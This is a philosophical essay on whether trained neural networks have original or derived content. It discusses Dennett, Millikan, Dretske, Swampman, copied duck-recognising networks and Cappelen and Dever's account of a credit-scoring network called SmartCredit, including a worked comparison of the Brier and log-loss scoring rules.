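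The stance also seems to make belief depend on who is observing. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) discusses Dennett's own example of Martians who can predict the closing Dow Jones average from the movements of particles. They never need to treat a stockbroker as having beliefs, and to them we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if we were believers to one observer and not to a cleverer one. His answer is that the Martians would miss a real pattern, because many different movements of particles would have amounted to the same order to sell shares. This is a good answer, but it moves him closer to his opponents, since it means the pattern exists independently of any observer.

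Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that predicting people requires assuming they are rational. We can predict that the moon will look larger to a friend when it is near the horizon without thinking that the illusion is rational. A chess player who always falls for the same trap is equally predictable. Dennett could reply that we still assume the player wants to win and knows the rules, but Fodor and Lepore anticipate this reply and say that it needs an argument. Their examples show that Dennett's intentional stance can't require perfect rationality, but a weaker version could survive them.

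### Can natural selection lend meaning?

Searle objects in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that natural selection doesn't think about anything, unlike the engineers who built the two-bitser with quarters in mind. He says that Darwin's major contribution was to remove purpose from evolution. On this view, natural selection has no purposes from which human meaning could be borrowed.

Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He counts this as an advantage, because a chain of borrowing has to end in something other than another mind whose content needs explaining. In *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), a reply to Fodor, he says that Darwin's theory can explain how meaning arises by small steps from what has no meaning. But a believer in original content can accept that explanation. If human content developed out of something that had none, people didn't get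 it from anything that already had it, which is close to what "original" usually means.

Natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, not for making noise. Similarly, someone can want a thing under one description but not under another, even if both descriptions fit it. Philosophers call this sensitivity to description "intensionality", with an "s", and Dennett thinks it justifies taking the intentional stance towards natural selection. Fodor (1996) objects in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* that the intentionality of minds is quite different from intensionality and can't be reduced to it.

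Fodor and Lepore add that taking a stance can't create or remove a fact. They imagine a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash away the soil and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. Telling this story doesn't affect whether protecting soil is the function of forests. Biology either supports the claim that a trait has a certain function or it doesn't, and if it does, any content that depends on that function is also a matter of fact. Ruth Millikan, whom Dennett lists as an ally, is closer to this position than to his. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* she traces their disagreement to his treating the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, a choice that always leaves some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes.

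Dennett's evidence for that freedom comes from animals. Many species, from fish to people, have visual mechanisms that are very sensitive to vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is useful because, in nature, the main thing that looks vertically symmetrical is another animal facing the viewer. The mechanism might signal "symmetrical pattern", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thinks we can support one of these readings only by studying how the mechanism helps the animal, and that there is no further fact about which is correct. The example gives us good reason to doubt that content is always precise, but not to think that a fish's content is borrowed from anyone else.

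Part of the trouble is that the word "derived" is ambiguous. *Symbols, Computation* (2012) has a section on this ambiguity and treats causally derived intentionality separately. A teacher may cause a pupil's belief about Napoleon, but the belief is still the pupil's own, whereas ink on a page depends on readers for its meaning. Natural selection caused us to have minds, so its role is more like the teacher's than the reader's.

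Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, develops this objection. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would call its colour derived. He argues that a computer's content is derived only if the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. He denies that selection explains a mind's function so completely. Selection acted on our ancestors' hearts, so to explain the function of a heart today, we must first say what makes it the same type of thing as theirs. Shape can't be the criterion, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent alone isn't enough, because an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg, yet they are different types of thing. Classifying hearts by function would be circular, because function is what we are trying to explain.

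In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa attribute four conclusions about intentionality to Dennett: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that the two don't differ, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The second and third are also hard to combine, because saying that all our content is derived means little if derived content is no different from original content. Adams and Aizawa accept that people may be born with some representations, but point out that genes don't use them.

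Dennett's claim that human content is borrowed is weaker than his comparison between people and machines. Natural selection may have given our internal states functions without interpreting us, and a similar process might give a machine's internal states functions without anyone interpreting the machine.

### Machines that learn

Dretske distinguished functions that people assign from natural functions, which don't depend on anyone's purposes. Dennett's vending machine, the two-bitser, has only an assigned function. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, adds that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they matter to the thing that manipulates them. He also held that people respond to what symbols mean, while machines respond only to the symbols. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that the fact that a symbol has a meaning doesn't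 cause anything in people either.

Dretske nevertheless made an exception for machines that learn, and he told Dennett that it could cover the survival robot, though not at the moment of its creation. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the later period, when it can misrepresent, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a natural function within one lifetime, selection can do the same for inborn states over many generations. He thought neither process makes the content fully determinate.

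Trained networks fit Dretske's exception quite well. Suppose engineers replace the two-bitser with a network that learns to recognise quarters from measurements of real coins. The engineers' intentions settle what the network's final answer is for, but they don't choose what its intermediate units respond to. It is therefore doubtful that those units meet Nanay's condition for derived content, which is that the programmer's design explains the function. The learning period also often has a definite end, because engineers commonly stop the training and fix the weights.

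But the whistle doesn't determine what the network's states mean. If the training coins included no quarter-balboas, training would have gone the same way whether the network was learning to detect US quarters or any disc of that size, weight and metal. In Panama it would accept quarter-balboas, and no one could tell from its training record whether it was making a mistake.

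## Swampman, the copied network and whether content needs a history

The coin network's training record only partly determines its content. But teleosemantic theories explain functions in a way that implies a network with no such record would have no content of its own, even if it sorted coins equally well.

### How a frog's signal gets its meaning

An item can have a function it can't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Teleosemanticists usually explain this by the gland's ancestry. Earlier pineal glands secreted melatonin, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, so natural selection kept the genes for such glands. They take an item's function to be, roughly, whatever earlier items of its type did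 that explains why the type still exists. Functions can also lapse. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs selected for flying, but recent selection has had nothing to do with flight, so flying is no longer their function.

Millikan applies this idea to signals. When a frog sees a small, dark, moving thing, its visual system produces an internal signal, and motor mechanisms respond by darting out the tongue. Millikan calls the visual system the signal's producer and the motor mechanisms its consumer. She works out what the signal means from the consumer's past. Frogs still have these mechanisms because they fed the frogs' ancestors. When they did so in the usual way, there was food at the place and time of the signal. So the signal means that there is frog food here now.

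Suppose someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog. The signal occurs, the tongue shoots out, and the frog gets nothing it can digest. The signal was false, because its content comes from the meals of earlier frogs, and pellets played no part in those. It would be false even if pellets now set it off more often than flies do. A signal also doesn't have to be right most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, who dive for cover. A false alarm wastes only a little energy, so the slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as enough slaps saved beavers in the past.

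Signals usually belong to a system. The length and direction of one part of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. Selection favoured the bees' use of this general rule, so a dance can have a definite content even if no bee has ever danced it before. A theory of content for trained networks needs to cover new cases in a similar way, because networks mostly work on inputs that were not in their training data.

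Philosophers who accept this general approach still disagree about the frog. Karen Neander argues that a frog's visual system can't respond to whether something is nutritious, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. She takes the signal to mean that something small, dark and moving is there, in which case the signal isn't wrong when the pellet triggers it. She also pointed out that a nearby crow may kill the frog before its meal does it any good, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the signal means "food, with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about all that, so its visual system can't have the function of reporting it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the content depend on what the producer can detect as well as on what the consumer needs.

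### The man from the swamp

In 1987 Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which Davidson called Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless concluded that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

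Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and had also denied that it would have beliefs. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) explains that her reason differed from Davidson's. Davidson's was that the double had no personal past in which it could have learned words by dealing with houses and friends. Hers was mainly that it had no evolutionary past, without which its brain has no functions to perform well or badly. Every actual person has both kinds of past, so for humans it makes little difference which one a theory requires. A trained network, by contrast, has something like a personal past but no evolutionary one.

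Many people can't believe that Swampman has no thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind, and this case was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. The difficulty gets worse if experience depends only on the present state of the brain. Swampman would then have a sensation of red whenever Davidson would have had one. It would presumably seem to him that something red was there, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this result by denying that experience depends only on the present brain, while Neander and Papineau separate experience from content. But many philosophers find it plausible that experience does depend only on the present brain, and phenomenal intentionality theorists reject the separation of experience from content.

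### Accepting the result

Millikan accepts that Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely. Her best argument is that nothing about his present condition could settle what he was thinking about. The fact that he would respond to Davidson's wife does not show that he is thinking of her, because one evening in the garden he may respond in the same way to her sister. To count this as a mistake, we have to say which circumstances matter. He would also respond to a woman in Australia who looks just like Davidson's wife, if she lived nearby, and he would fail to respond to the wife herself in a good disguise. Counting only normal conditions does not solve the problem, because conditions are normal only for someone or something. For Davidson, we can look to the conditions in which he learned to recognise his wife, but we can't do this for Swampman because he never learned to recognise anyone.

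Fodor's proposal about dogs and foxes may not avoid this problem, although it seems to use only facts about which causal links depend on which. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that his account refers to an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose perceptual systems are working properly. The account therefore depends on history if functions do.

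Millikan's argument shows that one definite content is very hard to get out of present dispositions. It gives less support to the conclusion that Swampman has no content at all. Dennett thinks that human content is often indefinite too, so he could say that Swampman's thoughts are merely less definite than ours.

Millikan also considers whether the dispute is only about words. William James told of campers who argued over whether a man had gone "round" a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree trunk, and the answer depended on what they meant by "round". She thinks the question about Swampman is different, because psychology can generalise about people only if they share descent. We can learn about others by studying one person because human genes are copied from earlier genes. Swampman resembles people but lacks this connection to them, so on her view no science covers both him and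 us.

Other defenders argue that our reactions to the story are poor evidence. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H2O, even though such water is impossible, and thoughts without a history may likewise be imaginable but impossible. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics concerns only what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so he allows that Swampman might have thoughts.

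### Asking for less history

Davidson thought Swampman would come to have thoughts once he had acquired a history of dealing with things. Nicholas Shea holds a similar view about representation in general. As Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises what works. Landau and Keren think Shea's view helps with language models, because it allows learning to do what evolution does in Millikan's theory. It also makes the result about Swampman easier to accept, since he would lack content only for a while.

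Some theories explain function without appealing to selection. Nanay proposed that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes would have functions from the start. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. These theories deal with Swampman better than with machines. A duck recogniser doesn't survive or reproduce in the relevant sense, and if we replace fitness with success at its task, we need to say who set the task.

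One contributor to *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an internet forum discussion, suggests another way to loosen the theory. On this proposal, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can understand them well by treating them as optimised to match the world, much as we explain a grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. Another contributor objects that Swampman has undergone no optimisation, and that treating him as if he had amounts to Dennett's intentional stance. The objection is right, and although the proposal may be true, it no longer explains content by history.

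### Functions that designers assign and functions that learning supplies

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske looks for the necessary history within a single lifetime. He distinguishes three types of representational system, which *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises. The symbols on a map get all their meaning from people. A gauge is causally connected to what it measures, but people still decide its function. A fuel gauge, for example, responds to the current in a wire as well as to the petrol in the tank, and it represents the petrol because people gave it that function. Maps and gauges therefore have derived content, while systems of the third type have natural functions and so have original content.

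Learning can supply such functions. Suppose an animal has an internal state that tends to occur when a certain tone sounds, and pressing a lever during the tone brings food. Conditioning will strengthen the link between the state and the pressing because the state tends to occur with the tone. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state to indicate the tone and to cause the pressing. If a car horn later triggers the state, the state misrepresents the horn as the tone.

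A trained network is hard to place in this scheme. Its designers choose the photographs, the labels and the formula for scoring errors for their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry stresses that a theory of original content can't rely on functions that depend on anyone's intentions, because it would then explain content by more content. On a strict reading of this rule, none of the network's functions can give it original content, just as the fuel gauge's function can't.

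The strict reading, however, would also imply that a laboratory animal's learned states have only borrowed content, because an experimenter chooses the tone, the lever and the reward for her own purposes. Few people would accept that conclusion. The same reasoning would apply to pupils, whose teachers choose what they read. The fuel gauge is different because its makers chose the needle's movement for its job on the basis of what it indicated, and nobody chooses an intermediate unit in a network that way.

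So the final label "duck" has an assigned function, as the coin network's final answer did. But the consumers of the intermediate states are the later layers, and if training kept a state because it correlated with bills or feathers, that state acquired its function through learning. Experiments are needed to show whether training selects particular states in this way, and a network trained on board-game moves provides some of the evidence.

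Someone who thinks the network borrows its content from its designers can still object that its reward is different from an animal's. Food is good for an animal whatever the experimenter wants, whereas a low error score is good only for the people who want a duck recogniser. This is a real difference, and anyone who thinks that a system's content must serve its own good should conclude that all the network's content is derived. But Dretske's account of recruitment depends only on what a state indicates and what it causes. On that account, designers can choose the data and the goal without being the source of what the states in between represent.

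Learning had another role in Dretske's earlier work. Some bacteria carry tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets might have the function of indicating such mud, or only the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a state is definitely about the more distant thing only if the creature can go on learning new ways to detect it. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so a creature only ever uses a finite list of signs. For a network, the list is complete when engineers fix the weights. By Dretske's test, the network's states might then be about duck-like patterns in photographs rather than ducks. Dretske later seems to have given up the test as a general requirement, partly because it would also rule out inborn perception.

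### A copy in Austin

Cappelen and Dever imagine a network on a computer in Oslo that learns from duck photographs, and they assume that its outputs are therefore about ducks. Someone then emails the program to Austin, where a computer now holds an identical copy that was not trained there. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the copy's states are about ducks too.

On Millikan's kind of theory, the Austin program's states are about ducks. Unlike Swampman, the program doesn't resemble its original by coincidence. It has these weights because the Oslo program had them, and the Oslo program had them because they worked on pictures of ducks. Similarly, a living person's heart took no part in the selection that gave hearts their function, but it has that function because it descends from hearts that did. If the Austin program labels a wooden decoy as a duck, it makes the same mistake the Oslo program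 would have made. If the email corrupts some of the weights so that the copy misses most ducks, the copy is still a duck recogniser, though a bad one, just as a damaged pineal gland is still a pineal gland.

A theory that requires a system's own learning gives a less certain answer, because it depends on what counts as the system. The program learned in Oslo and then moved, but the computer in Austin has learned nothing. Even if the system is the computer, its content wouldn't be derived in the usual sense, because it came from a predecessor and not from anyone who uses or interprets the copy.

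Human cases rarely raised the question of whether a copy inherits the content of the original. Children inherit organs from their parents, but they have to learn for themselves what a duck is. A machine that made an exact copy of an adult would raise the question, but Swampman doesn't, because the story specifies that he came about by accident. Software is copied routinely, and the better answer is that the copy inherits the content. Otherwise, a file would lose its content when someone moved it to a new computer.

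### A recogniser altered for another species

In a harder example from Cappelen and Dever, a network has learned to recognise photographs of Pacific black ducks, and its owners want one for eiders. They give a second program the old weights and a description of an eider's typical colouring, and that program changes the weights without any photographs of eiders. The new network picks out eiders reliably, though not perfectly.

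If its output still had the function that training gave it, the output would mean "Pacific black duck", and nearly every success with an eider would be an error, which is hard to believe. But no eider has played any part in selecting the new weights, so it isn't obvious how the output could mean "eider" either. Millikan can deal with this because she holds that a new item can take its function from the mechanism that produced it. The second program's job is to make recognisers that fit whatever description it receives. It received a description of eiders, so its product has the function of recognising eiders from the start.

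This gives the natural answer, but the content it supplies is derived from people. The second program's job came from its programmers, and the description meant eiders because a person wrote it. Any intermediate states that the alteration left alone, such as those that respond to edges or the outlines of bills, would keep the functions they acquired in training, so one network would contain both derived and original content. The output's content might also become original later. If the network's owners let it learn from its mistakes with eiders, the output would have a history with eiders as well, much as the flipper acquired a new function after flight.

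People can learn to recognise things from descriptions, as when a birdwatcher who has read about eiders identifies one the first time she sees it. Millikan allows that a person can get a concept through others who have dealt with the thing. But the birdwatcher understands and uses the description, while the network never reads it. The network is more like someone whose brain a surgeon has rewired so that she picks out eiders, and that case was as unsettled as this one.

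Cappelen and Dever suspect that many such questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by deciding how to interpret these systems. They make a similar point about a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories until it may no longer track cancer, and they note that a human researcher's use of the word "cancer" might drift in the same way. Their suggestion is plausible for the labels that people read, but less so for intermediate states. If our decisions could fix what those states are about, their content would be derived after all, and the network's history would matter only as much as we decided it should.

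### The same weights by chance

Suppose a faulty random-number generator fills a file with numbers that happen to match the Oslo weights exactly. The resulting program is Swampman's counterpart. It labels every photograph just as the Oslo program does, but on the history view none of its states is about ducks, and no inspection of the weights could reveal this. Matti Eklund has used Swampman against Cappelen and Dever's own theory, which also relies on history. This lack of content seems less strange in a machine than in a man, perhaps because nobody worries about what the program experiences. Similarly, spilt ink that happened to look exactly like Judy wouldn't be a photograph of her, even if it helped someone find her in a crowd.

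The program can still gain content. If someone starts to sort photographs with it, its labels will mean "duck" in the derived way, much as the two-bitser's state got a new meaning in Panama. If it goes on learning from feedback, its intermediate states can also acquire functions, as Shea says Swampman's can.

Very small networks are a complication for Papineau, who relies on there being no actual Swampmen. No one will ever get a working duck recogniser by chance, but a network with ten weights, each of which can take four values, has only about a million possible settings. A random generator could easily produce one that matched a trained network of the same size. The match would be a Swampman only if nobody had picked it for its performance. For Justin Garson, keeping some items and discarding others because of what they do is enough for selection. On his view, a program that generated a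 million small networks, tested them and kept the one that worked would have given that network a history of selection.

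## A credit-scoring network and the adaptation of human theories of reference

The main example in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that takes in facts about loan applicants and gives each a score. It gave Lucie a 550. A printout of its weights would show how her income and past debts led to that number, but not what makes the number mean that she is a high credit risk.

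Early in the book, a sceptical AI specialist called Alfred tells the philosophers to go away. He shares the borrowing assumption that all the meaning lies with the people who build and use the software. *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?* (Mścisławski, 2022), a review of the book, reconstructs the reply that people lose loans and become criminal suspects because of what such systems produce, so it isn't enough to say that the software is well written and the mathematics sound.

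That is a good reason to want an answer for Lucie, but Alfred could accept it and send her to the bank's staff, who in his view supply the meaning. The staff can get the meaning wrong, though. If they took a low score for a sign of safety, we would say they had misread it, so the score doesn't simply mean whatever its current readers think it means. Alfred might say that the designers' intentions determine what it means. But then he has a theory of content too, and he should explain how those intentions attach to the outputs of a network whose weights the designers didn't choose.

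### Removing the human parts

Cappelen and Dever claim that facts outside an AI system determine what its outputs mean. A network works only on numbers, so the same weights could perform the same arithmetic on figures about houses near a river and produce scores for flood risk. If SmartCredit's scores are about credit, part of the reason must lie outside the network, for instance in the records it learned from.

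They also claim that existing externalist theories are too specific to humans, and they propose abstracting from the human case. They identify what a condition in the theory contributes to fixing content, then look for something in the machine that makes the same contribution in another way. The risk is abstracting too far, since a theory that said only that "some relation" connects a word to what it means would cover every machine but wouldn't explain anything.

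There is usually more than one way to abstract, so they need a principle for choosing. They adapt one from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that the right interpretation of a person is the one that gives her the most knowledge. On Davidson's principle, it is instead the one that makes her right as often as possible. Suppose a woman looks at a stranger on a train and guesses his life story from his face. She gets nearly everything wrong, but by coincidence her guesses all fit a man in Peru. If we only wanted to make her beliefs true, we should say that they are about the man in Peru. But she wouldn't know anything about him, because her guesses fit him only by luck. She does know something about the stranger, because she can see that he is tall and has a beard. Williamson's principle therefore implies, as seems natural, that her beliefs are about the stranger.

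SmartCredit may have no knowledge to maximise, so Cappelen and Dever change the principle to maximise the interpreter's knowledge instead. On their version, we should prefer the theory of content that lets SmartCredit's users learn the most from it. They also allow that people and machines may have different goals. In Mścisławski's example, someone may want to know why she got a bad classification, while the system is only finding the minimum of a function.

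### Kripke's theory of names

In lectures in 1970, Kripke argued against the view, then held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Many people know nothing about Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole the proof. The description would fit Schmidt, but people who use the name "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, and what they believe about him would be false.

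On Kripke's account, people who use the name "Gödel" are connected with Gödel by a chain of speakers that goes back to the day his parents named him. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker he learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has no such intention, so the name refers to the aardvark when he uses it.

Kripke extended the account to words for kinds. Roughly, people once applied the word "gold" to some samples, and it has since referred to whatever substance those samples, or nearly all of them, were made of. People could therefore talk about gold for thousands of years without knowing what it was. Cappelen and Dever apply this kind of account to SmartCredit's use of "high risk".

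SmartCredit doesn't meet Kripke's conditions. It didn't take part in a naming event, nobody passed the phrase "high risk" on to it in conversation, and it doesn't intend to use the phrase as others do. If Kripke's account applies unchanged, SmartCredit's output means "high risk" only in the way a printed form does.

Cappelen and Dever replace these conditions with training. Engineers train the network on records of past borrowers whom people have labelled as high risk or not. The labelled borrowers stand in for the samples of gold. The adjustments to the weights stand in for the speaker's intention, because they repeatedly bring the output closer to the labellers' use of the phrase. The labellers learned the phrase from other people, so the chain remains, but its last link is a training procedure.

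This adaptation is sensible, and it allows for mistakes. Once training has given the output its meaning, SmartCredit is wrong if it classifies a safe borrower as high risk. But the replacement for intention is imperfect. A speaker can intend to talk about gold even when she mistakes a piece of brass for it, whereas training fits the network to labels that can themselves be wrong.

### Three borrowers with the wrong label

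Cappelen and Dever consider what happens if some of the network's training labels wrongly mark three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The network's output might mean "high risk", in which case it is wrong about the three. Or it might mean "high risk or one of A, B and C", in which case it is right about everyone. This is the disjunction problem again, with mistaken labels in place of the fox.

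Kripke's "nearly all" allows for a few pieces of fool's gold among the samples, because the other pieces share an atomic structure and the word "gold" picks out that structure. High-risk borrowers have no such hidden structure in common. One has lost his job, another gambles, and a third has lent all her money to her brother. They share a tendency to default, but they also share the label "high risk", which someone gave to A, B and C too.

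Knowledge maximisation does slightly better. The two readings are equivalent for any new applicant, since she isn't A, B or C. They differ only for those three, and there the longer reading is useless, because the bank already knows that A is A and learns nothing from being told that he is high risk or one of A, B and C. For everyone else, the shorter reading at least gives the bank the information it wants without requiring it to rule out that the applicant is A, B or C.

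The choice matters more if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the labellers marked everybody in one district as high risk, whatever their finances, and SmartCredit learned to do the same. If its output means "high risk", it is often wrong about people from that district, and they can complain. It would be absurd to say they have nothing to complain about because the output means "high risk or from that district" and so is never wrong about them. Yet counting up the interpreter's knowledge seems to favour this second reading, since it gives the bank a reliable truth about every applicant from the district, while the first gives it many falsehoods.

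The natural repair is to count some knowledge as more important. The bank wants to know who will default, and it can't learn that from the truths the longer reading supplies. Cappelen and Dever can make this repair because they let interpreters' interests help determine what a system's output refers to. But the correct reading then depends heavily on those interests, even in a case where the right answer seems obvious.

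### How the penalty for errors might change the meaning

Cappelen and Dever suggest that the formula used to penalise errors in training could also affect what the output means. They compare two common formulas. Suppose a borrower is high risk, but the network gives "high risk" a probability of only 0.01 and "not high risk" 0.99. The correct values were 1 and 0, so each probability is off by 0.99. The Brier rule adds the squares of the two errors, giving a penalty of 1.9602. If the network had given "high risk" a probability of 0.001, the penalty would have been 1.996002.

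The logarithmic rule, or log loss, depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. It is the logarithm of that probability without the minus sign. With base-10 logarithms, an output of 0.01 gives a loss of 2 and an output of 0.001 gives a loss of 3. The same change in output adds less than 0.04 to the Brier penalty. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 2, while the log loss has no upper limit.

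Training with log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily and may produce a network that sorts borrowers differently. In the adapted theory, training plays the role of the speaker's intention. Cappelen and Dever think that two networks trained on the same labels under different rules may express different properties. They add that the rule makes no difference if the network gets everything right.

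In fact the rules agree much more often than that. Imagine 100 borrowers whose records look exactly alike to the network, one of whom is high risk. The network has to give them all the same output, so it can't get everything right. Under the Brier rule, the average penalty is about 0.0198 if the output is 0.01 and 0.0200 if it is 0.001. Under log loss the figures are about 0.024 and 0.030. The rules disagree about how bad 0.001 is, but both prefer 0.01, which is the true proportion. This holds in general. If a proportion *q* of a group is high risk and the network's output for the group is *p*, the average penalties are:

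- Brier: 2*q*(1 − *p*)² + 2(1 − *q*)*p*²
- Log loss: −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Both are lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best output is the same under both rules whenever the network can match the true proportion in every group that its data distinguish. The best outputs differ only if the network can't fit the data that closely, perhaps because it is too simple.

Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose there are 800 borrowers, half of them high risk, and a very crude network can respond to either late payments or past bankruptcy, but not both. Late payments divide the borrowers into two groups of 400, one with 300 high-risk borrowers and the other with 100. Past bankruptcy picks out only 150 borrowers, all of them high risk, and leaves 650, of whom 250 are high risk. If the network gives the true proportion of high-risk borrowers for each group, the average penalties are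 as follows.

| The network responds to | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| Past bankruptcy | 0.385 | 0.235 |

The Brier rule favours a network that responds to late payments, and log loss favours one that responds to bankruptcy. In this case the scoring rule determines which fact about a borrower the network uses.

It is much less clear that a network's way of sorting borrowers determines what its output means. One jeweller may test for gold with acid and another by weighing the metal in water, and both mean gold even though they will sometimes disagree about a ring. On Kripke's account, this is because the meaning comes from the samples and the chain of speakers, not from anyone's test. The two credit networks learned from the same borrowers and labels, so the adapted account should imply that both mean "high risk" and that one is better at detecting it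 in some cases. To get a difference in meaning, Cappelen and Dever would have to let a network's way of sorting borrowers help fix what its output means. That would bring back something like the view Kripke rejected, that a speaker's own way of identifying a thing determines what she refers to.

Other changes to the formula do alter what the network estimates. Cappelen and Dever also describe a detector of defaults that turns into a detector of costly defaults. Counting an error about a costly default nine times as heavily as any other error could produce such a shift. Suppose that one of ten similar borrowers will default at great cost and the other nine will repay. The defaulter now counts as much as the other nine combined, so the best output is 0.5 instead of 0.1 under either rule. A loan officer who read 0.5 as the chance of default would be badly misled, even though no label had changed.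 This is better evidence that the penalty matters to content than the comparison of Brier with log loss.

### Talking about Lucie

For SmartCredit's output to mean that Lucie is high risk, it must also be about Lucie. SmartCredit probably does not use names as people do, so Cappelen and Dever turn to another externalist theory, which Gareth Evans and François Recanati helped to develop. On this theory, a person keeps a mental file on each thing she thinks about. The file is about whatever its information comes from, even if much of that information is false. If a woman believes her neighbour is a retired dentist but he is really a spy, her file is still about him because he is the man she sees over the fence.

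The theory calls seeing someone an "epistemically rewarding" relation, meaning a way of finding things out about them. SmartCredit doesn't see Lucie, but it receives facts about her income and debts from the bank's database. If we stop requiring the relation to be perception or memory, this link to the database may be enough to make the output about her.

The adapted theory is harder to apply when a record mixes information about different people. Suppose a clerk has copied another customer's debts into Lucie's record, so that the output depends on facts about both of them. A loan officer deciding on Lucie's application will take the output to be about Lucie, but someone tracing the debts may learn more by taking it to be about the other customer. Cappelen and Dever accept that what the output is about can depend on what its interpreters are trying to find out. They also ask whether the principle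 should maximise knowledge of particular people or more general knowledge.

Even with both parts in place, "Lucie" and "high risk" could be just two items on a list. To make a claim, something has to apply "high risk" to Lucie, which philosophers call predication. Cappelen and Dever follow Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who think that sentences represent the world because people perform acts of predication. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an act counts as predication if it has the function of producing judgements that guide action. SmartCredit's output leads the bank to refuse Lucie a loan, so it may have this function, whatever the network's internal design.

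However, the bank refuses the loan, not SmartCredit. SmartCredit's function seems to be one that people have given it, like the fuel gauge's function of showing how much petrol is left. A theory of predication that relies on functions also raises the same question about history as the Swampman case.

Mścisławski complains that the book moves from one theory to the next without enough justification, and that it doesn't say whether a theory that fails for today's systems might work for later ones. The complaint is partly fair. Using different theories for names and for predication is fine, since people may need both too. But Kripke's theory was first of all a theory of names, so it is odd that the book uses it to explain "high risk" and another theory to explain "Lucie". If knowledge maximisation is supposed to determine which theory applies, the book should explain why it leads to this choice.

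### Whether one general theory would do

Williamson's principle, as Cappelen and Dever use it, is about which theory of content is correct. They call it "meta-metasemantic" because it is one level above the theory itself. One can also ask what makes the principle correct, and so on without end. They accept this "endless hierarchy of theorizing" and think the only limit is how much of it people can follow.

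Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, objects that this is more than a practical problem. A theory of content is supposed to identify the facts that determine meaning. If further facts determine that those facts determine meaning, and so on without end, the meaning of Lucie's score depends on an endless chain of facts. Many philosophers think such chains are impossible, and even those who don't may doubt that there is one behind every credit score.

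Eklund has a simpler description. A general metasemantics covers every expression of every possible language, and it fails if it gets any of them wrong. A specific metasemantics covers only some expressions, such as the names in human languages. The specific theory is a special case of the general one, which doesn't have to belong to a higher level. On this view, knowledge maximisation is a candidate for the general theory, and it seems to belong to a higher level only because one can derive more specific theories from it.

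This removes the regress and requires little change from Cappelen and Dever, who could keep their treatment of SmartCredit and drop the talk of levels. But they would still have to say which version of the principle is general. Williamson's version concerns the knowledge of the person we are interpreting, and SmartCredit may have none. Their own version concerns the interpreter's knowledge. Applied to people, it would imply that what Lucie means by "mortgage" depends on what her listeners want to find out, which is hard to accept. If each version is right for its own cases, neither is general, and we still need an explanation of why people and machines fall under different versions.

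In their later paper on whether AI needs a fundamentally different theory, Cappelen and Dever argue that externalism itself depends on contingent facts about our languages. Eklund partly agrees. There could be people who use "water" for any clear liquid that fits a certain description, so that their word, unlike ours, covers the liquid in the other lakes. What fixes the meaning of their word would then differ from what fixes the meaning of ours. But perhaps nobody could have thoughts at all without the right connections to their surroundings. Externalism could then be true of every possible speaker, even if the details varied between languages.

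Eklund also doubts that anyone needed AI to see that human theories are too narrow. Swampman already shows that a theory built around evolution can be right about people and wrong about a possible thinker. AI is real and Swampman isn't, but that makes no difference because these theories are supposed to hold in all possible cases. Swampman is even the better example in one way, because he is so like us that we naturally credit him with thoughts, whereas we can always say that talking as if a machine had content is merely convenient.

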